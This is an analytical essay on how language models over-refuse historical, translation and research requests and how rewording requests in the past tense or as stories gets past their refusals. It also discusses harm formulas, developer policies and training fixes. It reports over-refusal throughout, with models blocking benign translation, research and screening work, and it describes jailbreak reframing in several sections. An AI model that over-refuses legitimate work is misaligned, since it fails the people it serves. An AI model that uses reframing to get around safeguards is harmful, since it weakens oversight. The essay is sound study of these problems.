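Osman Agha, an Ottoman subject, spent 11 years as a prisoner of war in Austria and finished his memoir in 1724. For *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro translate it into English one sentence at a time. Gemini left 208 of the 755 Ottoman Turkish sentences untranslated. Tekgürler sent those again, and 174 (23% of the total) were still missing. When the source was a German translation of the memoir, 19% of 1,699 sentences were missing after two tries, so the unfamiliar language explains little of the failure.

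Google's filter rated each sentence for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Dangerous content, which includes instructions for harmful activities, is the category closest to operational detail, but it applied to only 41 of the 174 missing sentences. The filter blocked the other 133 purely for harassment, hate speech or sexual content, which are hard to avoid in a war memoir.

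One blocked sentence describes how a captor beat Osman Agha and sent him to a blacksmith's workshop to be put in shackles. The filter flagged it in all four categories. Tekgürler thinks the filter labeled it sexually explicit because the Ottoman word for a workshop means a brothel in modern Turkish. With the filter off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge", using context that the filter had missed.

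Turning the filter off didn't always help, though. In *LLMs for Translation*, Gemini still failed to translate a test sentence in which a 15-year-old girl says she was sexually assaulted. A court or an aid organization might need to translate a sentence like that. Tekgürler points out that in a long text, a missing sentence is easier to overlook than a badly translated one.

### Refusals in other historical work

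In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot told a reporter it didn't know how to discuss the Holocaust. On a second try, it began to answer and then deleted its response, according to Semafor's *Microsoft's new AI Prometheus didn't want to talk about the Holocaust*.

More recent refusals are less sweeping. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of them and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the page "History of abortion" another 100 times, it refused every time, but it never refused a page about skilled workers. GPT-5 also refused the abortion page and a related one, citing "potentially dangerous procedural details" and medical dosages. This objection at least concerns operational detail, but repeating a public Wikipedia page gives almost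 no uplift.

OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged 2.4% of the pages, and violence was the reason in 81.5% of those cases. The flagged pages included one about human rights violations in Turkmenistan and an account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

These rates are only a rough guide to historical work. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, and historians seldom ask a model to repeat a whole page. Historians of China also lose answers to refusals that have nothing to do with harm. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China, such as the persecution of the Uyghurs, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

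Filters can be more disruptive when a prompt contains many documents. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) used prompts with up to 1,024 ordinary Wikipedia abstracts. Z.ai rejected every 1,024-abstract prompt for its GLM-5.3 model, and Moonshot rejected most of them for Kimi K3. Neither company said which passages caused the rejections.

A simple calculation shows why long prompts are vulnerable. Suppose a filter wrongly objects to one harmless document in 1,000, at random, and rejects the whole prompt whenever it objects to any part. A prompt with *N* documents then gets through with probability

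0.999^*N*,

which is 99% for ten documents, 90% for 100 and only 36% for 1,024. A filter that looks very accurate on single pages could therefore block most attempts to search an archive.

Models also refuse to analyze some testimony from living people. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. On average the models refused 44% of the requests, often because an excerpt was too graphic. Larger models might refuse less, but the researchers wanted models that could run on the university's own servers to keep the interviews private.

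A model can also fail a historian without refusing. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) found that models rarely made up history completely when asked neutral questions (0.8% to 4.2% of answers, depending on the model). More often, they left out or softened the worst facts. Futurism's *Education Station* reports that chatbots impersonating historical figures such as Anne Frank similarly tend to avoid students' difficult questions.

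Inaccuracy was a bigger problem than refusal in an older audit. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) reports how three chatbots answered questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine in September 2023. Even the best combination of chatbot and language was fully accurate only about half the time. Asked how many Jews were killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941, ChatGPT answered 30,000 to 60,000, while the established number is about 33,000. Current models are probably more accurate, but a low refusal rate wouldn't show that they are.

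### How do models do on XSTest?

*XSTEST* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, is the best-known test of over-refusal. It contains 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, 25 in each of ten types, and 200 unsafe questions made by slightly changing the safe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person.

One of the ten types concerns historical events, with questions such as what happened on the Trail of Tears or why Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait. These are the shares of safe questions that each model fully refused:

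| Model | Historical events | All safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 32% | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 4% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 6.4% |

Llama 2 refused eight of the 25 history questions with its original system prompt and only one without it, so the prompt caused most of these refusals. Mistral 7B answered every history question, but without safety instructions it answered even the most unsafe questions in the test. GPT-4 did best overall and refused all but one of the unsafe questions. Röttger and colleagues think models over-refuse because they are too sensitive to particular words.

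XSTest is now nearly too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested six models on it in 2026, and they refused between one and seven of its 250 safe questions (0.4% to 2.8%). Problems still appear on harder tests such as OR-Bench-Hard, a newer collection of acceptable requests that sound harmful, where safety filters blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5.

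History is still among language models' weaker subjects. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmless questions from Wikipedia and tested 24 models. On average, the models refused 13.3% of the questions about sensitive historical and political topics. The researchers favored questions on which models disagreed, so the refusal rate for ordinary history questions is probably lower.

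XSTest's published examples of history questions ask what happened or why, and can be answered fully without describing a method. Questions about how people did something are harder. A model could score perfectly on XSTest and still, when asked how an old fraud worked, either refuse or give advice that would help a new fraudster.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes an experiment closer to this distinction. It started with 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or text to send, that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. When each was rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the model consistently answered 263 of them in four fresh attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, the expected number would have been about 29.

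Changing who would benefit had almost no effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of requests with a socially useful beneficiary and 76.5% of otherwise identical self-serving ones. This suggests that a historian who gets a refusal will often do better by asking for an explanation than by mentioning a good cause. But an explanation doesn't help a translator, who needs the whole text.

### How much detail does a historian need?

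Suppose a historian asks how an old investment fraud worked. The organizer promised a 50% profit after three months and paid early investors with money from later ones. If 100 people invested $100 each and he spent the money, he owed them $15,000 three months later and needed 150 new investors to pay it. The number of investors he needed after *n* rounds was

100 × 1.5^*n*,

which is about 5,800 after ten rounds and 330,000 after twenty.

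The historian needs this arithmetic because it explains why the fraud had to collapse. She also needs to know why people trusted the organizer and what the regulators missed. Little of this would help anyone run a fraud today. An answer would become operational if it included a sales script for a new scheme or a way around the checks that banks use now.

Other kinds of historical work call for different details:

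| Use | Harmless example | What the user needs | Where operational detail begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching an atrocity | "Why did villagers take part in massacre M?" | Orders, propaganda, fear, and the people who refused | New propaganda against a group living today |
| Translating an archive | A prisoner's letter about a beating | Every sentence, including the insults | A dangerous method in the document that still works |
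| Explaining a past attack | "How did thieves rob museum M in 1911?" | Their route, the guards' mistakes and what changed afterwards | A way to defeat a lock or alarm still in use |
| Studying a weapons program | "Why did program P take ten years?" | Budgets, politics and the general causes of delay | Technical solutions that would help build the weapon |

The translator has the least room for compromise because a translation missing a sentence is incomplete, whereas a summary can omit a dangerous step and still be good.

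### Planning for harm that hasn't happened

People who assess threats or write scenarios also need models to discuss harmful events, but there is little published evidence on how often models refuse their requests. The closest measurements come from biology, where some models refuse many acceptable requests.

*RefusalBench* (2026) compared three versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 prompts, with five attempts at each. Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the benign research prompts, and the later Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both refused all of the dual-use prompts, which were the ones they were supposed to refuse. The benchmark measures how well a model separates the two groups with

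*J* = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

This score fell from 1 − 0.329 = 0.671 for Opus 4.5 to 1 − 0.766 = 0.234 for Opus 4.7. The newer model refused far more legitimate research, and there were no dangerous requests left to catch that could offset those refusals.

*BioFirewall* (2026) had models screen biological sequences for signs of danger, which is defensive work. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37 of 100 benign sequences and 57 of 100 that stood in for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71, respectively, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Refusing to screen the dangerous sequences is also a failure, and arguably the worse one, because screening is meant to find them.

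Much of epidemic preparedness needs less sensitive information. Suppose a town expects 1,000 new infections a day at the peak, 2% of patients need a hospital bed, and they stay for seven days on average. The town then needs about

1,000 × 0.02 × 7 = 140 beds.

A planner might want a model to vary these numbers, estimate staffing and compare the effects of closing schools. The planner doesn't need operational detail, which would begin with ways to make the disease spread more easily.

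The same approach works for other questions about the future:

| Use | Harmless example | What the user needs | Where operational detail begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | "Which paintings in museum M are most at risk of theft?" | Past thefts, likely motives, general weaknesses and rough probabilities | Steps for getting past a particular alarm |
| Scenario planning | "What would a three-day power cut do to town T?" | The effects on water, phones and hospitals, and when they would start | A method for causing the power cut |
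| Event forecasting | "Will inflation be above 3% next June?" | A probability and the reasons for it | Nowhere, since the answer contains no harmful method |

A model may also decline to forecast because it doesn't know the answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) asked models for lottery, basketball and market results. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined most often for lotteries, less often for basketball and least often for markets, which matches how difficult each was for the model. Two smaller Gemini models never declined, but that doesn't make them more useful if they were guessing.

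It is sensible for a model to decline to name a winning lottery number. But a forecaster who asks about inflation usually knows that nobody can be certain, and wants a probability rather than a reminder of the uncertainty.

### Forecasts in the form of stories

Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, found that changing the temporal framing could get GPT-4 to make forecasts when direct questions often failed. The model's training data officially ended in September 2021, and in the spring of 2023 they asked it about late 2021 and 2022.

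For the Oscars, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. The other prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants sent each prompt 50 times. These are the shares of GPT-4's answers that named the actual winner:

| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
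| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

The older GPT-3.5 improved less consistently. Its share of correct answers rose from 17% to 80% for Best Actor, but only from 1% to 2% for Best Supporting Actor.

GPT-4 gave no forecast in 100 attempts when asked directly about inflation and unemployment. It gave monthly figures when asked to write a scene in which an economics professor lectures on the past year, but they were mostly inaccurate. It did better when asked for a speech by Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve. The unemployment figures in these speeches followed the actual decline, and their range included the true rate every month.

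The inflation figures were less impressive. For October 2021, the middle 90% of them ran from 2.5% to 6.25%, and a range that wide can easily include the right answer. The figures were also closer to what consumers expected at the time than to actual inflation.

Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had made ChatGPT less likely to make predictions, because some could break the company's rules on topics like financial advice, and that asking for a story avoids this restriction. They also suggest that storytelling itself may help a model use what it learned in training. They couldn't separate the two explanations.

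The Oscar figures suggest that much of the effect came from overcoming GPT-4's reluctance to choose a winner. For Best Actor, it named a single winner in only 26 of the 100 direct answers, and 19 of those (73%) were right, so most of the increase from 19% to 97% came from getting it to choose someone. But reluctance can't explain all of the effect. For Best Actress, only 13 of about 60 direct choices were right, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five nominees, while 42% of the stories were right. The prompts differed in other ways too, since only the direct one included an instruction to consider the buzz around the nominees and patterns from previous years.

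Another possibility is that the training data included some text from 2022. Pham and Cunningham tested this by asking about lottery numbers, basketball results and the highest-grossing films of early 2022, and GPT-4 got them all wrong. Its poor record on Best Picture also counts against a leak, because that result was widely reported. These checks are reassuring, but they don't rule out a leak about particular actors.

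The experiment also covered only five awards. Asking the same question 100 times measures how consistent a model is, but Will Smith's Best Actor win is still a single event. So the 97% doesn't mean that GPT-4 would be right about 97% of such events, or that it gave Smith a 97% chance of winning. Someone who needs a probability could be badly misled by treating the model's consistency as one.

This forecasting method is now outdated. Developers have given models web search, which GPT-4 didn't use in this experiment, and newer systems often use recent news and combine several estimates. The result is still a useful example of inconsistent refusal, because an inflation forecast is no more harmful in a direct answer than in an imaginary speech.

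### Events after the training cutoff

An event in the user's past can still be later than anything in the model's training data. In tests run in the summer of 2025, Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused to repeat Wikipedia pages because they mentioned "future events" in 2024 and 2025 that it couldn't verify. Many of those events had already happened. GPT-5 refused a page on the term "tech bro" because the page contained recent claims about real people. Both models repeated many other pages about events after their cutoffs, so the date alone doesn't explain the refusals.

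Telling a model about a recent event doesn't guarantee that it will use the information well. When Pham and Cunningham added Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to the prompt for Powell's speech, GPT-4's figures for both inflation and unemployment became less accurate.

When a model mistakes a recent event for a future one, it can turn a factual question from a historian of the recent past or an analyst of current threats into a hypothetical one. If a health official asks how an outbreak spread last month, a model without that information should look it up or explain that its data ends earlier. If it treats the outbreak as a future event, it could speculate or refuse when the official needs to know what happened.

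## How can a harm rule be written so that time reference does not decide?

Said and Sani end their audit by proposing "Invariant Alignment". They want models to refuse consistently across requests with the same meaning, and to recognize harmful intent whatever the language or time frame. This is a reasonable response to their results, but it has two gaps as a rule for judging requests.

The rule covers only refusals, so a model that refused every question about museum thefts would be consistent but useless to a historian. It also treats intent as part of a question's meaning, although intent belongs to the person asking. A more complete rule would compare requests by what is likely to happen if the model answers them.

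### A definition

Two requests that differ only in their time reference should get equal responses if the chance of misuse, the severity of the possible harm, and the uplift and benefit of the best answer are all the same.

An equal response to requests that differ only in time reference means the same decision and the same level of detail, though a question about the past can still be answered in the past tense.

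Four quantities are enough to compare harm with benefit:

- *p* is the chance that the person asking will try to misuse the answer.
- *u* is the uplift, measured here as the increase in the chance that such an attempt succeeds.
- *s* is the severity, meaning the loss if it succeeds.
- *b* is the benefit of the answer, averaged over everyone who sends the request.

The expected harm is *p* × *u* × *s*, and an answer is worth giving if

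*b* > *p* × *u* × *s*.

A model can usually do more than answer fully or refuse. It can compare several possible answers and choose the one with the highest

benefit of the answer − *p* × (uplift of the answer) × *s*,

where refusing scores zero. The chance of misuse depends on who is asking, but the uplift depends on what the model writes. A user can disguise the first much more easily than the second.

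### Three requests about the same crime

The example is a crime X that costs its victim $100,000 and a method for it that still works. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Request | Chance of misuse | Uplift | Expected harm | Benefit | Give the full answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What are the steps for doing X?" | 1% | 5% | $50 | $5 | No |
| "What steps did people follow to do X?" | 0.2% | 5% | $10 | $5 | No |
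| "Why did X become common, and what ended it?" | 0.2% | 0.1% | $0.20 | $5 | Yes |

The second request is one fifth as risky as the first because fewer of the people who ask in the past tense mean harm, but that isn't enough to change the decision. The third request has the same tense and chance of misuse as the second, but the model should answer it because its answer gives one fiftieth of the uplift.

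The tense could change the decision for a less serious crime. If the model could only give the steps or refuse, it should give them whenever the severity is below *b*/(*p* × *u*), which is $10,000 for the direct request and $50,000 for the past-tense one. For a crime that costs $20,000, the model would refuse the direct request and grant the past-tense one, and both decisions would follow from the formula as long as the chances of misuse stayed the same.

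Many past-tense requests are also less clear than the ones in the table. "How did people do X?" could be asking for the steps or the story. Suppose that most people who ask it want the story, so that an account without the method is still worth $4 to them on average. For the $100,000 crime, the options are:

| Response to "How did people do X?" | Benefit | Expected harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
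| The full method | $5 | $10 | −$5 |
| An account without the method | $4 | $0.20 | $3.80 |
| A refusal | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The model should give the account. Refusing would be safer by only 20 cents and would fail nearly everyone who asked.

### When should a time reference count?

A time reference can be evidence of what someone plans to do, which changes *p*, the chance of misuse. Someone who asks how to rob museum M on Friday is much more likely to be planning a robbery than someone who asks how thieves robbed it in 1911. If *p* rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, the expected harm of the same answer is 500 times higher.

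In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user mentions that they have been considering joining the terrorist group ISIS. OpenAI marks a general description of the stages that recruits typically go through as a violation. The same rule allows factual discussion in historical analysis, so a historian of terrorism might get a similar description. The difference is the user's stated interest in joining. Tense has little to do with it, since "I decided last year to join" is just as worrying.

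**Obsolescence.** The method may no longer work, which reduces *u*. If a trick for opening a lock gives an uplift of 5% where the old lock is still in use, and only 2% of buildings still have one, the average uplift is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%.

For a $100,000 crime and a 0.2% chance of misuse, the expected harm drops from $10 to 20 cents. But the date in a question doesn't show that the method is obsolete. Companies replace locks and software, while a chemical reaction that worked in 1900 still works today. A model has to use information about the method itself to judge whether it is obsolete.

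The wording of a request may also reduce the uplift, *u*, by asking for less detail than a method, which changes what the best answer contains. Questions about causes or consequences often do this, and so do requests for forecasts. Forecasts by very capable models may be an exception. If a model answers a question about future weapons by working out an unpublished design, the uplift could be greater than for a historical question, because the user couldn't have found the design anywhere else.

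**Urgency.** Time can also affect *b*. If someone writes that they mixed two cleaning products ten minutes ago and now feel dizzy, the past tense describes an emergency, and quick advice on ventilation and medical help could save their life. OpenAI wants users of its own products to have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". A model that treated every mention of dangerous chemicals alike would fail this person.

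In all four cases, the time reference changes the decision by changing one of the quantities in the formula. If someone wants a model to be more lenient about the past, we can reasonably ask which quantity the past tense changes and by how much.

### What happens once people know that the past tense works?

The past tense is some evidence of innocence as long as people who mean harm mostly ask directly. That is unlikely to last if models refuse the direct question but answer it when it is reworded in the past tense.

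Suppose that 2,000 people ask for the steps of a crime that costs $20,000, and 12 of them mean harm. A thousand ask in the present tense, including 10 of the misusers, and a thousand ask in the past tense, including the other 2. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that someone who asks in the past tense is a misuser is

P(misuser | past) = P(past | misuser) × P(misuser) / P(past) = (2/12 × 0.6%) / 50% = 0.2%.

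With an uplift of 5%, the expected harm of answering the past-tense version is $2. The direct version has a 1% chance of misuse and an expected harm of $10. If the benefit of answering either version is $5, a model that can only give the steps or refuse should answer the past-tense version and refuse the direct one.

Now the misusers who got refusals find out about this policy and start to reword their requests:

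| Direct askers who switch, out of 10 misusers | Misusers among past-tense askers | Expected harm per past-tense answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 1,000 | $2.00 |
| 3 | 5 of 1,003 | $4.99 |
| 4 | 6 of 1,004 | $5.98 |
| 10 | 12 of 1,010 | $11.88 |

Once four of the ten misusers have switched, the answer does more harm than good. If all ten switch, the policy stops none of them and still refuses the 990 honest people who ask directly.

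The past tense would by then be evidence of bad intent. A model could respond by refusing past-tense requests and answering direct ones, but the misusers would switch back. Treating both versions the same removes the incentive to switch tense. The chance of misuse is then 0.6% for both, the expected harm is $6, and the model should withhold the steps from everyone.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec applies this reasoning to a different problem. In its example, a 41-year-old father asks a model to change his mind about a political candidate. The model may give general arguments but may not tailor them to him, because otherwise a manipulator could get around the rule by posing as the target. Pretending to be interested in history is even easier, since the user only has to change a verb.

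It is uncertain how many real misusers would reword their requests. Some are careless, and many have never heard of research on jailbreaks. But the trick has been public since 2024 and is easy to try, so relying on their ignorance would be unwise. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a verified job at a hospital, should keep more of its value. A stated plan to hurt someone should too, since nobody gains access to information by inventing one.

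This is no reason to refuse the history of X, because even if all 12 misusers ask for it, its uplift is still only 0.1% and the expected harm is about 24 cents per answer. The best reason to have the rule depend mainly on the answer is that misusers can seem more innocent by rewording a request, but the rewording doesn't make a general account of a crime more useful to them.

### A possible wording

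A model can't measure these quantities precisely, so a written rule has to turn them into questions that a model or a person labeling data can answer. It might read:

> Consider what a full answer would let a reader do today. If a detail is too dangerous to give when someone asks plainly in the present tense, leave it out however the request is phrased. Count a time reference only if it shows what someone plans to do, whether a method still works, how much detail the user wants, or how urgently someone needs help. If a question about the past could be asking for either the method or an account of what happened, give the account.

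Because of the Bayesian argument, the second sentence ignores any difference in who tends to ask each version, which makes it stricter than the formula. The last sentence protects historians from refusals, but it won't help someone with a good reason to want the method itself.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's rules on history have changed in form since 2025. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version reorganized around five values. One is harm minimization, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as combining fixed safety limits with attention to the likely effects of a model's actions.

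In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. The detailed rules from October 2025 are therefore probably still a good guide to OpenAI's approach, though individual sentences may have changed.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI divides harmful content into types, and historical context matters for only some of them. Dangerous methods are "restricted content", and OpenAI allows no historical exception for any of it, as with the drug recipe. The model may still transform restricted material that the user provides, for example by translating it. This makes sense for an archive, because the user already has the text, but a translation can help someone who couldn't read the original to do harm.

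OpenAI also treats disguised content, such as text in code or in another language, as equivalent to the plain version. It doesn't mention tense, but the same principle should cover an answer that changes "mix A with B" to "they mixed A with B". In Said and Sani's audit, the most common type of unsafe answer presented usable help as an educational look at the past. A general exception for historical answers would have allowed many of those answers.

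Historical context can make gore, extremist propaganda and hateful language acceptable. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. The good answer quotes a slogan from a 1930s leaflet, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people. The bad answer quotes the same slogan and says it was common in the 1930s. Both answers give the date, but only the one with the critical explanation is acceptable.

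Propaganda and weapon recipes need different rules because they cause harm in different ways. Propaganda does harm by persuading people, and a critical explanation can weaken that effect, but adding one to a weapon recipe leaves the recipe just as useful.

Most of these rules base the judgment of harm on the answer. In September 2025, OpenAI also changed its preferred style of refusal to "safe completion", which it expected to make responses more helpful near the limits of what a model may do. This fits the formula well, because a partial answer is often better than a full answer or a complete refusal.

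But in one example in the 2025 version, OpenAI judges the request. A user asks the model to suppose someone has a tiny sample of a pathogen, then asks how to produce more of it. OpenAI wants a flat refusal and gives malicious intent as the reason. The refusal is clearly right, but the request states no intent, and a curious student could have sent it. A better reason is that the answer could help someone kill a great many people. If intent were the reason, a more innocent-sounding version of the question, such as one about how scientists did it in the past, might seem to deserve an answer.

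In a shoplifting example in its first Model Spec (May 2024), OpenAI conceded that a different framing of the question might lead to a similar outcome. That may be tolerable for shoplifting, where the harm is minor, but the same leniency would be reckless for pathogens.

According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version also requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects are just as real. The rule covers what a model does, not what it tells people, but the same reasoning applies to both. If a user calls a situation imaginary but the instructions would work in reality, the model should judge them as real instructions.

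### How Anthropic's approach differs

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The difference shows in how the two companies handle context:

| Subject | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| History | No exception for dangerous methods, but exceptions for propaganda, hateful language and gore | Judge the substance of a request and avoid relying on superficial features |
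| Hypotheticals | Refuse a dangerous request even if it begins with "suppose" | Engage with clearly hypothetical scenarios, but consider what the answer adds |
| Intent | Assume good intentions if a request is ambiguous, and refuse firmly if they are malicious | Imagine everyone who might send the message, and take clear ill intent as a reason to withhold help |
| Absolute limits | Root-level rules that users and developers can't override | A few hard constraints, including one against serious help with mass-casualty weapons |

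Anthropic's approach is closer to the formula. Claude can estimate *p* by imagining 1,000 people who send the same message, and *u* by asking how much an answer adds. The weakness of this approach is that the mix of people who send a message changes with the policy. If Claude imagined the people who sent past-tense questions before 2024, it would underestimate the chance of misuse.

OpenAI's rule on dangerous methods ignores context altogether, so a request's time reference does not change the outcome. This makes the rule easier to apply consistently, but a model following it can withhold a method that is obsolete or provides almost no uplift.

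Both companies set absolute limits for the gravest harms, and the formula helps explain why. Suppose an attack would cause $100 billion in damage, an answer would raise its chance of success by 1 in 1,000, and the benefit to an ordinary user is $5. The answer is worth giving only if the chance of misuse is below

5 / (0.001 × 100,000,000,000) = 1 in 20 million.

No model can tell from a question's wording that the chance is that low. A fixed rule is better than estimating the chance for every request, which would only add opportunities for a clever framing to produce a wrong estimate.

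The examples that accompany a rule also matter. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples in the Model Spec because several considerations point to the same answer, which doesn't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For time references, a useful example would show two requests that seek the same steps in different tenses, followed by a third that keeps the past tense but asks only for the history. The 2025 version includes a neutral question about ISIS and a request for a recruitment pamphlet, but the contrast between them is too easy to teach this distinction.

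### Does invariance throw away useful context?

People normally use context to understand one another, and models would perform worse under a rule that ignored it. The 2026 Model Spec has a new subsection called "consider context carefully", which, according to Newsroom America, explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. If past-tense questions really do come from more honest people, ignoring tense seems to waste useful evidence.

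The objection is right about the strictest kind of invariance, which requires the same response to every version of a request, whatever its time reference implies. A model following that rule would have to treat requests about the 1911 museum theft and one planned for Friday alike, and refuse a harmless forecast because it had refused to give instructions. The conditional definition allows different responses in both cases because the chance of misuse or the uplift differs.

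There is still a cost when tense is honest evidence and the rule ignores it. In the example with 2,000 people and a $20,000 crime, giving the steps to everyone who asks in the past tense produces a net benefit of $3,000 before any misusers switch. After they all switch, it produces a net loss of $6,950. If these are the only two possibilities, and the only alternative is to refuse, ignoring the tense is better when the chance that the misusers switch is above

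3,000 / (3,000 + 6,950) ≈ 30%.

So someone who is confident that misusers won't learn the trick could reasonably favor leniency for crimes of this size.

Most of the loss disappears if the model can tell the story without giving the steps. If that account is worth $4 to the average person who asks in the past tense, the thousand people gain almost $4,000, which is more than they would gain from the steps even before anyone switches tense. People who need the method itself still lose, such as a conservator who wants to know exactly how a forger aged a painting. Because a few words in the past tense are weak evidence of such a need, the model should consider the rest of the conversation or ask what the details are for. If the possible harm is modest, a convincing explanation may be enough.

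## Which training methods make refusals follow the substance?

The most direct approach is to add refusals of harmful past-tense requests to the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this in 2024, and the trained model refused nearly all such requests, but it also refused many more acceptable ones. Newer methods seem better at avoiding this trade-off, though researchers have tested most of them only on other kinds of jailbreak.

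### Adding past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion randomly chose 50 of their 100 harmful requests for training and kept the other 50 for testing. They paired 394 past-tense versions of the training requests, about eight for each, with the same one-line refusal. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of these examples and ordinary conversations.

The number of refusals was the same in every mixture, so a higher share of refusals means fewer ordinary conversations. The attack success rates are for 20 attempts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

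| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations | Success, direct | Success, past | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 0% | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | About 19,300 | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | About 7,500 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | About 3,500 | 0% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | About 900 | 0% | 0% | 61% |

Training on the 2% mixture clearly improved the model, which made fewer errors of both kinds than Llama-3 8B, whose rates were 27% and 19%. But reducing the first error rate from 24% to zero more than tripled over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve the trade-off, which is plausible given how much the ordinary conversations helped.

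The first row isn't quite comparable with the others. The other two judges gave the original model success rates of 47% and 73%, which are impossible with 50 requests, so that row probably covers all 100. The split was random, so the difference shouldn't matter much.

A bigger problem is that the over-refusal figures come from borderline requests in general, not from questions about history. All 394 fine-tuning examples of past-tense questions about dangerous subjects ended in a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse any such question. The over-refusal rate for historical questions could be much higher than 22%, and the experiment wouldn't have detected it.

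Andriushchenko and Flammarion also didn't report how the fine-tuned models handled future or conditional versions. The training may have fixed the problem in only one tense.

### Teaching a model to copy its own refusals

Consistency training uses a model's response to a plain prompt as the example for an altered one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of it on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. The output-based version works as follows:

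1. Take a harmful request in plain wording and turn it into a jailbreak, for example by adding a role-play.
2. Send both prompts to the model, and keep the pair only if the model refuses the plain prompt and answers the jailbreak.
3. Fine-tune the model to respond to the jailbreak with the refusal it wrote for the plain prompt.

This produced 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. Nobody has to write the refusals, and a developer that changes its policy can generate new ones from the updated model.

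The activation-based version compares a model's activations, the lists of numbers with which it represents each token. Training reduces

average of ‖*h*(altered prompt) − *h*₀(plain prompt)‖²,

where *h* is an activation in the model during training and *h*₀ is the corresponding activation in the original model. The average covers all layers of the network and the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. The model never sees an example of a good answer. It only learns to process the altered prompt as it would process the plain one.

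The table gives the share of jailbreaks that succeeded on two tests and the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the models answered on two other tests.

| Model and training | ClearHarm jailbreaks | WildguardTest jailbreaks | XSTest, answered | WildJailbreak, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation-based | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
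| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output-based | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, activation-based | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, output-based | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |

Output-based training stopped far more jailbreaks than activation-based training on both models, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. Activation-based training usually caused fewer refusals of harmless requests than output-based training did. The two sets of harmless prompts are small (86 and 105), so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

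Irpan and colleagues left out training examples of harmless requests to compare the methods on their own. They expect adding such examples would reduce over-refusal. They didn't test changes of tense, and they don't report separate results for the history questions in XSTest. Still, the Gemini figures suggest that output-based training alone would make a model refuse more questions from historians.

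### Correcting a model's own answers

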